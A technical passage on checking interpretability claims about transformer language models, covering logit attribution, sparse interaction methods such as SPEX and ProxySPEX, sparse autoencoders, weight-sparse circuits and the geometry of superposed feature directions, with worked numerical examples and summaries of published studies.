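With the normalisation scale fixed, a transformer's logits are a sum of contributions from its components. Multiplying one component's output by the last matrix W gives its direct contribution to the logit of each possible next token, a method called *direct logit attribution*. An analyst can split an attention head's contribution further, into one part for each token the head reads.

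Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, used this to study how the language model Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads respond mainly to the subject and raise the logits of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others respond mainly to the relation and raise the logits of many countries. If the first group adds 3 each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the second adds 2 each to "Italy" and "Spain", then "Italy" gets the highest total, 5, although neither group raises it above the other answer. Mixed heads do both, and feed-forward layers also raise many answers that fit the relation.

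Chughtai and colleagues call this mechanism additive because several different components each push towards the right answer. Additivity in the subject and the relation would instead require one term that depends only on the subject and another that depends only on the relation. Part of the mechanism comes close to this. Some subject heads promote "basketball" for Michael Jordan even if the prompt asks for his country, and the main relation heads hardly depend on the subject. But the mixed heads often favour the correct answer when they attend to the relation tokens, because information about the subject has already reached those tokens. Chughtai and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. They studied only short prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions, and they warn that dividing contributions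 by token may mislead in longer texts, where models move information between tokens.

An analyst could test the stricter claim with four prompts that combine two subjects with two relations. If the subject and the relation had separate effects on the logit for "Italy", changing the relation would shift that logit by the same amount for both subjects.

Normalisation makes the contributions approximate. Suppose the stream has two numbers, and a simplified normalisation divides them by the length of the vector. One head writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4). The length is 5, so the first number becomes 3/5 = 0.6. Without the second head, the length drops to 3 and the first number becomes 1. The second head wrote nothing to the first number but still affected it through the scale. If the analyst fixes the scale at 5, the heads contribute 0.6 and 0 to the first number. These contributions add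 up correctly for the original run but don't predict what happens when a head is removed.

Other components can also compensate for a missing one. Suppose that head A adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and head B adds 2 only when A is removed. Direct logit attribution correctly gives A a contribution of 3, but removing A lowers the logit by only 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and found that this kind of compensation is widespread. It usually restores only part of the lost effect, though on some prompts it overshoots. The final normalisation causes some of the compensation. A head's direct contribution therefore doesn't reliably predict what the model would do without it. To find that out, an analyst has to remove the head, together with any others that might take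 its place.

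## Checking sparsity

A model can be sparse in its inputs, its interactions or its internal parts, and any one of these can hold without the others. For example, a masked-input function could return 1 when the number of passages kept is even and −1 when it is odd. Every passage matters, because masking or restoring any of them flips the output, but only one Fourier coefficient is non-zero, the one for all the passages together. A function that returns 1 if ten particular words are all present and 0 otherwise ignores every other word in the text, yet it has 1,024 non-zero coefficients. A network could compute either function with many active units or with few.

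### Few inputs

To measure how much an input matters, an analyst can draw random maskings, flip that input in each one, and average the squared change in the output. In the earlier example with "not" and "good", flipping "good" changes the output by 3 when "not" is masked and by 1 when "not" is present, so the average is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. This average is always four times the sum of the squared coefficients of every set that contains the word, which here is 4 × (0.25 + 1) = 5. Butler and colleagues call that sum the input's *influence*. The single-word coefficient alone would give 4 × 0.25 = 1, so a ranking by linear effects would badly underrate "good".

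Most words in a long text may be irrelevant. Testing words in groups, as the junta testers described earlier do, then takes fewer runs than flipping each one separately. The analyst redraws the settings of a whole group at random and splits the group in two if the output changes. Redrawing is safer than flipping the whole group, because flipping two passages together doesn't change the output of the even-or-odd function above.

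### Finding a few interactions among 2ⁿ

A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ Fourier coefficients, and computing any one of them exactly requires running the model on all 2¹⁰⁰ maskings. If nearly all the coefficients are zero, a few well-chosen queries can find the nonzero ones.

Suppose a model scores the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", and the only non-zero coefficient is 2, for the pair "never" and "fails". The output is then 2 if the model receives both words or neither, and −2 if it receives just one. The output is therefore 2 when every word is masked. Restoring only "never" or only "fails" changes it to −2, while restoring any other single word leaves it at 2. Seven queries are enough to find the one non-zero coefficient among 64, because restoring a word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes that word and leaves the others unchanged.

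Long texts need even fewer queries per word. Suppose 1,000 words are numbered in binary, with ten digits each, and the one non-zero coefficient belongs to a single word. Each query restores all the words that have a 1 in a particular place, and the output changes sign from its starting value exactly when the unknown word is among them. Ten queries and the starting value therefore give the word's number. If the coefficient belongs to a set of several words, each output combines their digits. To separate them, Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, takes its groups of words from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used in digital communication. About t × log₂ n queries are enough to identify a set of up to t words in a text of n words.

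The remaining problem is handling several large coefficients at once. If the example also has a coefficient of −1 for "impress" alone, the output is 2 − 1 = 1 with everything masked and 2 + 1 = 3 with "impress" restored. The average of the two outputs, 2, is the sum of all coefficients for sets without "impress". Half the difference, (1 − 3)/2 = −1, is the sum of all coefficients for sets with it. This separates the 64 coefficients into two buckets, each with one nonzero coefficient. Repeating the pair of queries with each of the other five words restored in turn identifies both sets and takes 12 queries in total.

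Nobody knows in advance which words will separate the coefficients, so SPEX forms eight groups of words at random. These give 2⁸ = 256 buckets, and a coefficient's bucket depends on whether its set has an odd or even number of words from each group. If few coefficients are large, most buckets contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX uses three different random groupings, because two coefficients that share a bucket in one grouping are usually in different buckets in another. Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from its bucket in each grouping, which may leave another coefficient alone in a bucket.

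For a text of 467 to 973 words, this takes 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 queries, a tiny fraction of the number of possible maskings. But for 11 words, the same settings take 16,128 queries, more than the 2,048 an analyst would need to run every masking.

In a real model the other coefficients are small instead of zero, and together they can reverse some of the signs. The code corrects a limited number of these errors. The simplest version of the decoding works only if the number of words in the interaction plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so SPEX can still identify an interaction of three words if two signs are wrong. It may miss an interaction of six words however large its coefficient is.

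Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness (R²) on 10,000 random maskings per text. They used DistilBERT, a small model trained to classify film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B for two sets of questions about a text, DROP and HotpotQA. These are some of the averages:

| Task | Length | Coefficients found | R², SPEX | R², best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
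| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 59 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The row for 32 to 63 words is good evidence of sparsity, since 150 coefficients out of billions or more explain 93% of the variance. For the shortest reviews the function is hardly sparse, because SPEX used 37% of the coefficients that exist. The longest reviews have the fewest coefficients, but R² falls too, so SPEX may be missing more of them, and the lower count doesn't show that the model treats long reviews more simply. On the longer DROP texts, more than half of the variance is unexplained, and that part could come from a few large interactions that SPEX missed or from thousands of small ones.

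A list of interactions can also suggest an experiment. Kang and colleagues changed the well-known trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and added that pulling the lever might strain a muscle. GPT-4o mini still wrongly favoured pulling the lever 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley", which fits the idea that the model was reacting to the familiar version. Llama-3.2-3B was right only 11.8% of the time. For that model, SPEX scored many words in the final sentence, which mentions the strain, as harmful to the right answer, whereas SHAP scored several of them as helpful. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which supports the SPEX result.

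### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs to explain one answer is a lot. ProxySPEX, the later method by Butler and colleagues, reduces the number by first training a cheap imitation of the model:

1. Draw random maskings, with an even chance of keeping each word.
2. Run the model on each masking and record the output.
3. Fit *gradient-boosted trees*, which are many small decision trees added together, each one trained on the errors that the earlier ones left.
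4. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees.
5. Keep the largest coefficients and, if it helps, refit their values to the recorded outputs.

The fourth step is exact and requires no further model runs. Suppose a tree splits first on "not" and then on "good", and its outputs are those from the earlier example, 0 and 3 when "not" is masked and −1 and −2 when it is present. When "not" is masked, the average is 1.5 and half the difference is (0 − 3)/2 = −1.5. When "not" is present, the average is −1.5 and half the difference is 0.5. Averaging these results across the two sides gives 0 for the constant and −0.5 for "good". Taking half the difference between the sides gives 1.5 for "not" and −1 for the pair. These coefficients match the earlier ones. The coefficients of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' coefficients.

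A decision tree picks one split at a time, choosing whichever reduces the error most, so it easily finds a pair of words if at least one of them has an effect by itself. In the example where only the pair "never" and "fails" has a non-zero coefficient, no single split reduces the error, so this rule doesn't lead the tree to the right words. ProxySPEX relies on such cases being rare. To find out how rare they are, Butler and colleagues listed the sets of inputs with the largest coefficients. For each set, they removed one input at a time and calculated what share of the resulting smaller sets were also on the list. If the list is the constant, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three score 1 and {1, 3} scores ½, because {1} is on the list and {3} isn't. The average is ⅞. On real examples, the average was always above 80%. The coefficients came from SPEX, which doesn't assume that smaller sets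 also have large coefficients, so the result isn't circular.

The tests covered four datasets: 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, and 50 examples each from HotpotQA, DROP and a set of captioned images. No model had more than 8 billion parameters. The number of runs grew with the length of the input, and would be between about 1,300 and 5,300 for 100 inputs.

On the reviews and the captions, about 200 coefficients matched the R² of the full set. ProxySPEX also matched the R² of SPEX on these two tasks with about a tenth of the runs. The 80% figure comes from the same tasks. Their models, DistilBERT and CLIP (which compares images with text), are far smaller than a modern language model. The evidence for the Llama models is less direct. ProxySPEX had a higher R² than linear fits there, and it was better at choosing which inputs to remove to change the output most.

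Butler and colleagues took 96 attention heads from three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B, switched off random subsets of them 5,000 times, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions each time. They then used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep. On the other 111 questions, the model kept more of its accuracy with these heads than with heads chosen using a linear fit or with the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in later layers.

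The evidence for sparsity is a high R² on maskings that ProxySPEX didn't use for fitting, not a short list of interactions. ProxySPEX would return a short list for any function, because it keeps only the largest coefficients. A low R² may mean that the function has many small coefficients, that the subsets of its interactions don't have large coefficients, or that there were too few runs. Butler and colleagues confirmed the second possibility on an artificial function with ten random interactions of five inputs each, where the trees did badly although the function was very sparse.

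As with monotonicity, an analyst can test the search by adding a known effect to the data and checking whether the search finds it. For example, the analyst can choose three words, add 1 to each recorded output whose input contains exactly one or all three of them, subtract 1 from the other outputs, and run the fitting again. This adds a single coefficient of size 1 for the three words together and takes no new model runs.

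Each fit describes a single text, so a claim about how a model handles film reviews in general requires a sample of reviews and should include the worst R² as well as the average. As with additivity, R² mostly measures how well the fit matches the model on texts with about half the words masked, so the analyst should also compare the two on the full text and on versions with one or two words missing.

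### Zeros depend on the axes

Rotating the vector (5, 0) by about 53 degrees gives (3, 4), which has the same length but no zeros. A rotation can likewise turn a vector with a single 1 and 99 zeros into one with 0.1 in all 100 places. If the next step in a network multiplies the vector by a matrix, an engineer can rotate the matrix to match, and the output stays the same. The number of zeros in such a vector therefore depends on the axes and gives no information about the learned function.

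ReLU units differ from the residual stream because the ReLU acts on each number separately. It leaves (3, 4) unchanged, but if that vector is rotated to (4, −3), the ReLU turns it into (4, 0). In general, no rotation of the next matrix can undo that change. An analyst can therefore meaningfully count how many ReLU units are active, but must choose a set of directions before counting in the residual stream.

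### Active units in ordinary models

Some recent language models use the squared ReLU, which also returns exact zeros. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted these zeros in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H, a model with 8 billion parameters. On average 92.7% of the activations were zero, and the lowest average in any of 256 batches of text was 91.8%. They also trained a model with 162 million parameters and measured it every 300 steps. About half of its activations were zero at the start, as expected if positive and negative values are equally likely, and the share rose quickly to 82%. The training objective did not reward zeros, so this is evidence that ordinary training can produce sparse activations. Different tokens activate different units, so the result doesn't imply that 90% of the units are useless.

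Most language models use smooth functions such as SiLU instead, which give many small values and no exact zeros, so the analyst needs a cut-off. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, keep the largest activations until they make up a chosen share of the total absolute value, and set the others to zero. With activations of 6, −2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, a share of 80% keeps the first two and zeroes 60% of the entries. They then raise the number of zeros until accuracy drops below 99% of its original level, and call the highest share of zeros before that point the *critical sparsity*.

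They applied this to Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on nine sets of questions. Larger models generally tolerated more zeros, though size alone didn't determine how many. Feed-forward layers in these models compute two vectors from their input and multiply them entry by entry, and the product tolerated more zeros than the input or either of the two vectors. Tolerance also varied by task. In LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked text over several steps, the critical sparsity of the product was 83% on one test of common sense and 51% on another. A cut-off that is harmless on one task may therefore hurt performance on another.

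Critical sparsity is a weaker test than R² because it depends on the number of right answers, which can stay the same while the probabilities change. Szatkowski and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, since a rule tuned to each layer might allow more zeros.

Engineers can also impose sparsity. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 blocks, called experts, in each layer and runs only 8 of them for each token. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations. On average, fewer than 30 of its feed-forward activations per layer are non-zero. This shows that few active units can be enough, but it is not evidence about models trained without the penalty.

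### Sparse autoencoders

For the residual stream, analysts often learn the directions from data with a sparse autoencoder. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use a common version:

z = TopK(Ex + b),  x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation. The matrix E and the constants b produce one reading for each feature direction, and TopK sets all but the K highest readings to zero. The columns of D are the directions, and x̂ is the sum of the K selected directions, each multiplied by its reading, plus the constants c. Training adjusts both matrices to make x̂ close to x. Miller and colleagues use 65,536 directions and K = 20 for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

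Fewer active directions usually mean a larger reconstruction error. Suppose the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It reproduces the activation (3, 4) exactly as 5 times the last direction. For (3, 3.5), the best single direction is also (0.6, 0.8), but 4.6 times that direction is (2.76, 3.68), which is off by 0.3, or 6.5% of the activation's length. Two active directions, 3 times (1, 0) plus 3.5 times (0, 1), reproduce it exactly. An analyst who reports that an activation "consists of" a few concepts should therefore report the error too.

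TopK is set to keep 20 directions and would do so even for random noise, so the count can't show that the model's own activations are sparse. A small error is not conclusive either, because a larger dictionary makes a small error easier to achieve. A dictionary with one direction for every activation in the training data would reproduce each of them with a single active direction. The analyst should measure the error on new text and compare it with that of a control, such as an autoencoder of the same size trained on random vectors with the same averages and correlations as the activations. If the control's error is about as small, the sparse description reveals little about the model.

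The analyst can also check how the error affects the output by putting x̂ in place of x, letting the rest of the model run, and measuring how much worse its predictions become. Miller and colleagues retrained the language model with the autoencoder in place, so that everything passing through that layer had to go through 20 directions. On school maths problems, the retrained model's accuracy was a little below the 66.5% to 77.7% that models with 7 billion parameters had reached with the same training data. The original Gemma model may not work with 20 directions at that layer, even though the retrained one does.

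Different autoencoders can also find different dictionaries for the same activations, and Miller and colleagues cite evidence that no dictionary is definitive. The angles between the directions, covered in the next section, contribute to this problem.

### Mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoided a learned dictionary by making the model itself sparse. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of non-zero weights shrank gradually during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about 1 in 4 activations to be non-zero.

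To see whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that can do the task with every other unit frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with similar overall prediction error. Switching off only the circuit's units severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needed them.

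Part of the sixteenfold difference follows from the definition of a connection, which is any non-zero weight between two units in the circuit. Almost every weight in an ordinary model is non-zero, so an ordinary circuit with the same number of units would have many more connections. An analyst still has to explain those connections, but the ratio doesn't measure how many separate steps each model uses.

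The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a unit or a single channel that reads from or writes to units. One unit in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the whole network. The circuit for counting brackets is less isolated, because its 6 channels have 283 connections and related parts left out of the description have another 1,217.

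Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to correctly predict an error. The circuit detects open brackets and averages the result over the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. When given long nested lists, the model closed one bracket where two were needed. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. However, the researchers had chosen their three worked examples because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

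*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, and that this is not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

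They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with maps that translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

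## Checking near-orthogonality

The sparse autoencoder that Miller and colleagues placed inside Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 feature directions, but the model's residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions. At most 2,304 directions can be at right angles to each other, so most of the features must overlap with others. An analyst can still ask how large the overlaps are and whether they matter.

### More directions than dimensions

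Researchers call it *superposition* when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines this precisely by requiring that the directions representing the concepts overlap and that a single decoder can recover the strength of every concept from the activation to a stated accuracy.

The smallest case has two concepts in one dimension. Their strengths, f₁ and f₂, are each 0 or 1, and the network stores only the number h = f₁ − f₂, so the two directions have a cosine of −1. ReLU(h) recovers the first concept and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present, because h is then 0. If each concept is independently present 5% of the time, both are present in one case in 400, and R² is 95% for each concept. No linear reading of h gets above 50%. Two concepts can therefore have directions as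 far from orthogonal as possible and still be easy to tell apart, provided that they rarely occur together and the network applies a non-linear step.

A high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly orthogonal directions. The probability that two random directions in m dimensions have a cosine beyond ±ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2), which shrinks exponentially as m grows. In 2,304 dimensions, a billion random directions would almost certainly include no pair with a cosine beyond ±0.2.

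However, small pairwise cosines don't guarantee that a decoder can separate sums of directions. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A ReLU decoder recovers any single concept exactly. But the three directions sum to zero, so an activation with all three concepts at equal strength is identical to one with none.

### Coherence and the Welch bound

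*Maximum coherence* is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in a dictionary. *Mean coherence*, as Miller and colleagues define it, is the average squared cosine over all pairs. The three directions in the plane have pairwise cosines of −½, so their maximum coherence is ½ and their mean coherence is ¼.

No three directions in a plane can improve on either number. This follows from the *Welch bound*, which for d directions in m dimensions is

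mean coherence ≥ (d − m) / (m(d − 1))

The maximum coherence is at least the square root of the same quantity. The proof of the bound starts by scaling every direction to length 1 and building an m-by-m table whose entry in row a and column b is the product of coordinates a and b, summed over all the directions.

1. The squared entries of this table add up to the sum of squared dot products over all d² ordered pairs of directions, including each direction paired with itself.
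2. The m entries on the diagonal are sums of squared coordinates. They add up to d, because each direction has length 1.
3. The squares of m numbers that add up to d come to at least d²/m.
4. Pairing each direction with itself accounts for d of this, which leaves at least d²/m − d for the other d(d − 1) pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the bound.

### What random directions would give

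The average squared cosine between random directions is 1/m. Here m is 2,304, so if this dictionary's directions were random, a typical cosine would be 1/√2,304 = 1/48, or about 0.021.

| 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions | Lower limit | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine (root mean square) | 0.0205 | 0.0208 |
| Mean coherence | 0.00042 | 0.00043 |
| Largest cosine | 0.0205 | about 0.13 |

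Random directions are already within 2% of the lowest possible typical cosine, so no training method could do much better on that measure. The largest cosine between random directions is about 6.2 times the typical one because there are about 2.1 billion pairs. A cosine of 0.3 would be 14 times the typical value, which is too large to be due to chance and would need an explanation.

Calculating all of these cosines takes about five trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics card does in seconds. An analyst should record each direction's largest cosine with any other as well as the mean, because a few bad pairs hardly change the mean. If every direction in a random dictionary had an exact duplicate, the typical cosine would rise only from 0.0208 to 0.0212, yet a change along any direction would change its duplicate's reading by the full amount.

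This baseline assumes that the directions spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions. If they mostly lie in 400 of them, the cosine between two random directions is typically 1/√400 = 0.05 in size. Drawing random vectors with the same average and covariance as the dictionary's directions gives a fairer comparison.

With few concepts present, overlaps of this size cause little error. If 19 other concepts are present at strength 1, the false reading along a random direction is typically √19/48, or 0.09. A guarantee that holds in every case is much harder to get. Miller and colleagues restate a theorem that no other description of an activation is as short as one with K active directions if K is less than ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the maximum coherence. When μ is 0.13, the theorem covers descriptions with at most 4 active directions. For it to cover the 20 that their autoencoder uses, every cosine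 would have to be below 1/39, or 0.026. A dictionary that fails the condition may still give unique descriptions, but the theorem no longer guarantees them.

### Spill-over from changing one direction

Suppose an analyst adds δ times one direction to the residual stream. Interference then changes the reading along another direction by δ times the cosine between them. Miller and colleagues turn this into a bound on the model's output. They assume that the activation is a sum of directions multiplied by concept strengths, that later layers read each concept along its own direction, and that a matrix A converts the readings into logits. They then compare the output probabilities with those of an ideal model that reads every strength without interference. If K concepts are present at a time, with independent strengths that have an average of zero and a variance of σ², the squared distance between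 the two sets of probabilities is on average at most

½ ‖A‖² (d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

Here μ is the mean coherence, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The term Kσ² accounts for interference from before the change, and δ² accounts for what the change adds.

The bound shows what spill-over depends on, but it's too loose to predict the amount. For the dictionary above, (d − 1)μ is 28.4 with random directions and can't fall below 27.4. With 20 concepts present and σ and δ both equal to 1, the bound is about 300‖A‖². The squared distance between two sets of probabilities never exceeds 2, so the bound is informative only if ‖A‖ is below about 0.08. In a small simulation by Miller and colleagues, with 12 directions in 8 dimensions, lower coherence reduced the mismatch, but the bounds weren't tight there either.

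### An orthogonality penalty in Gemma 2 2B

Miller and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model. They further trained four copies of an existing autoencoder, adding a penalty of λ times the sum of squared dot products between its directions. They set λ to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen directions at each step. They then froze the directions and retrained the language model around them on mathematics problems.

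Overlap was highest without the penalty and fell with each increase in λ. Miller and colleagues conclude that directions don't tend towards orthogonality unless training pushes them there. The comparison shows that the penalty works, but measuring how far the unpenalised dictionary is from orthogonal requires a random baseline. For 1,024 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the sum of squared cosines over all pairs would be about 227. The directions must have length 1 for this comparison, because shorter vectors have smaller dot products at the same angle.

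The penalty did not significantly affect accuracy on school maths problems. To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 directions that represent male first names and chose 30 problems about men or boys. Whenever the direction for the original name became active, they switched it off and added the direction for a different name. Testing all the combinations gave 3,960 examples. The new name appeared in the answer in 62.2% of examples without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, while accuracy was again about the same.

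In another example, they replaced the direction for "Mike" with one that responds to aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" instead and still got the right answer, 624 pages.

The evidence on side effects is more mixed. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original answer survived the swap, and how much the mix of active directions changed:

| Penalty λ | Share of original answer kept | Change in active directions |
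|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty gave the smallest side effects, but the two weaker ones gave larger side effects than no penalty, even though they also reduced the overlap. Swaps of places and animals also changed the mix of active directions less under the strongest penalty than under none. But only one autoencoder was trained for each value of λ, and the reported uncertainty comes from resampling the examples, so it doesn't include differences between training runs. Several runs per penalty would show whether the gain at 10⁻⁴ comes from the angles. The test was also easy in one respect, because a person's name doesn't affect the answer to a maths problem.

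### When overlap is useful

The penalty applies to every overlap, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlap can help a network when concepts tend to occur together. Suppose two words always appear in the same texts, and a network stores both along the same direction, as vectors of length 1/√2. If the words have values f₁ and f₂, the reading for either word is ½f₁ + ½f₂. Since f₁ and f₂ are always equal, this reading is exactly right, even though the cosine between the two vectors is 1.

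Prieto and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage and trained a small network to compress and recover the list, using the same ReLU design as the toy models of superposition described earlier. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with an R² above 0.5 on new passages, but close to zero when it received each word alone. The other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. In passages that covered similar subjects but didn't contain "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

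The twelve months formed a circle in this network, with "Christmas" near December. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two months were orthogonal. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words at an R² of 0.5, while another 4,073 reached that level only with a non-linear decoder.

Whether a network shares directions like this depends on its number of dimensions and how it was trained. Related words formed clear clusters in 200 dimensions and weaker ones in 800, but the clear clusters returned when training included weight decay, which favours small weights. The shared arrangement needs a total squared length of only m, while giving d words separate directions of length 1 takes d. Language models are also trained with weight decay, so it may favour shared directions in them too, but Prieto and colleagues acknowledge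 that their network is much simpler than a language model.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different uses of a direction. A network that reconstructs ordinary text can benefit from certain words appearing together, but an analyst who changes one concept breaks that pattern. In the two-word example, raising only the first word's strength by 1 raises both readings by ½, so an isolated change is impossible.

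Angles between concepts' vectors can also be meaningful when the concepts don't occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction of one US city from another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. A linear map from its internal vectors predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them reduced it to 22.4%. Neighbouring cities have similar vectors here because the network uses their positions to compute its answer.

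Shi and colleagues describe related evidence from language models. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days and months in circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of the activation in the plane of the circle had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation at that layer. But the cosines between dictionary directions don't always show which directions belong together. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) couldn't separate the directions for colours, days and temperatures using cosines, but could using statistics on which directions were active together.

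To test whether a particular overlap is useful, an analyst could make the two directions orthogonal, put the altered dictionary back into the model, and compare its predictions on texts that contain both concepts with its predictions on texts that contain only one. If the overlap helps the model, predictions should get worse mainly where both occur. Gemma's unchanged maths accuracy suggests that the model could do without many of its overlaps, although it had been retrained to suit the new directions, and school maths rarely depends on the kind of association that helped with "Beatles". General text with many rare names would be a harder test.

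### The choice of inner product

The cosine between two directions depends on the coordinate system. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Replacing every activation (a, b) with (a − b, b) turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. As with the rotations in the previous section, adjusting the next matrix to match keeps the output the same.

An analyst can allow for this by replacing the dot product u·v with a more general *inner product*, uᵀMv, where M is a fixed matrix. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) makes the original pair orthogonal without changing the network. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed an inner product that, as Prieto and colleagues put it, preserves the structure of language. Unrelated concepts may therefore be nearly orthogonal under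 one inner product but not under the ordinary one.

This freedom makes it easy to pass the check by accident. For any set of up to m linearly independent directions, some M makes them all exactly orthogonal. The analyst should therefore fix M before looking at the directions under test. With more than m directions, the freedom is limited because the Welch bound applies for every M.

Spill-over depends on how later layers read the activation. A layer can read the first concept in the example along (1, −1) and the second along (0, 1). Adding (1, 1) then changes the second reading by 1 and the first by 1 − 1 = 0, so there is no spill-over even though the concepts' directions are 45 degrees apart. A sparse autoencoder also has separate reading directions, the rows of its matrix E. An analyst should multiply these by the directions in D, because the cosines within D alone can overstate the interference.

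Shi and colleagues calculate how much it can help to read concepts along directions other than their own. If the concepts' strengths are independent with equal variance and their directions are spread as evenly as possible, the best linear reading has d/m times less error than reading each concept along its own direction, where d is the number of directions and m is the number of dimensions. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the error is about 28 times smaller.

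### Angles that come from training the dictionary

The directions in a sparse autoencoder are estimates, and training can tilt them. Suppose a model has orthogonal directions a for "animal" and b for "dog", and every text about a dog is also about an animal. The activation is then a for other animals and a + b for dogs. A dictionary with a and b needs two active directions for a dog, while a dictionary with a and a + b needs only one and reproduces every activation just as well. Training for sparsity favours the second dictionary, whose directions have a cosine of 0.71 although the model's own directions are orthogonal.

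Chanin and colleagues (2025) call this *absorption*. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin's team found a case in Gemma 2 2B, where a direction for words that begin with S stays inactive on "short", which has its own direction. An orthogonality penalty discourages this error because it favours the directions a and b over a and a + b. But the penalty would cause a different error if the model's true directions overlapped.

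The angles between a dictionary's directions can also look normal when the dictionary hasn't found the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, generated activations from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, then trained autoencoders with 3,200 directions on those activations. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.8.

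In another experiment, on real language models, they kept parts of the autoencoder frozen or close to their random starting values and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87, and fully trained ones 0.90, on a standard measure of how well a description in words predicts when a direction is active. A set of frozen random directions passes any check against a random baseline by construction, so near-orthogonality is not evidence that a dictionary is correct. Some tests do detect random directions. For example, Makelov and colleagues (2025) found that a frozen random dictionary was much worse at controlling GPT-2 small's behaviour on a task about who gives something to whom.

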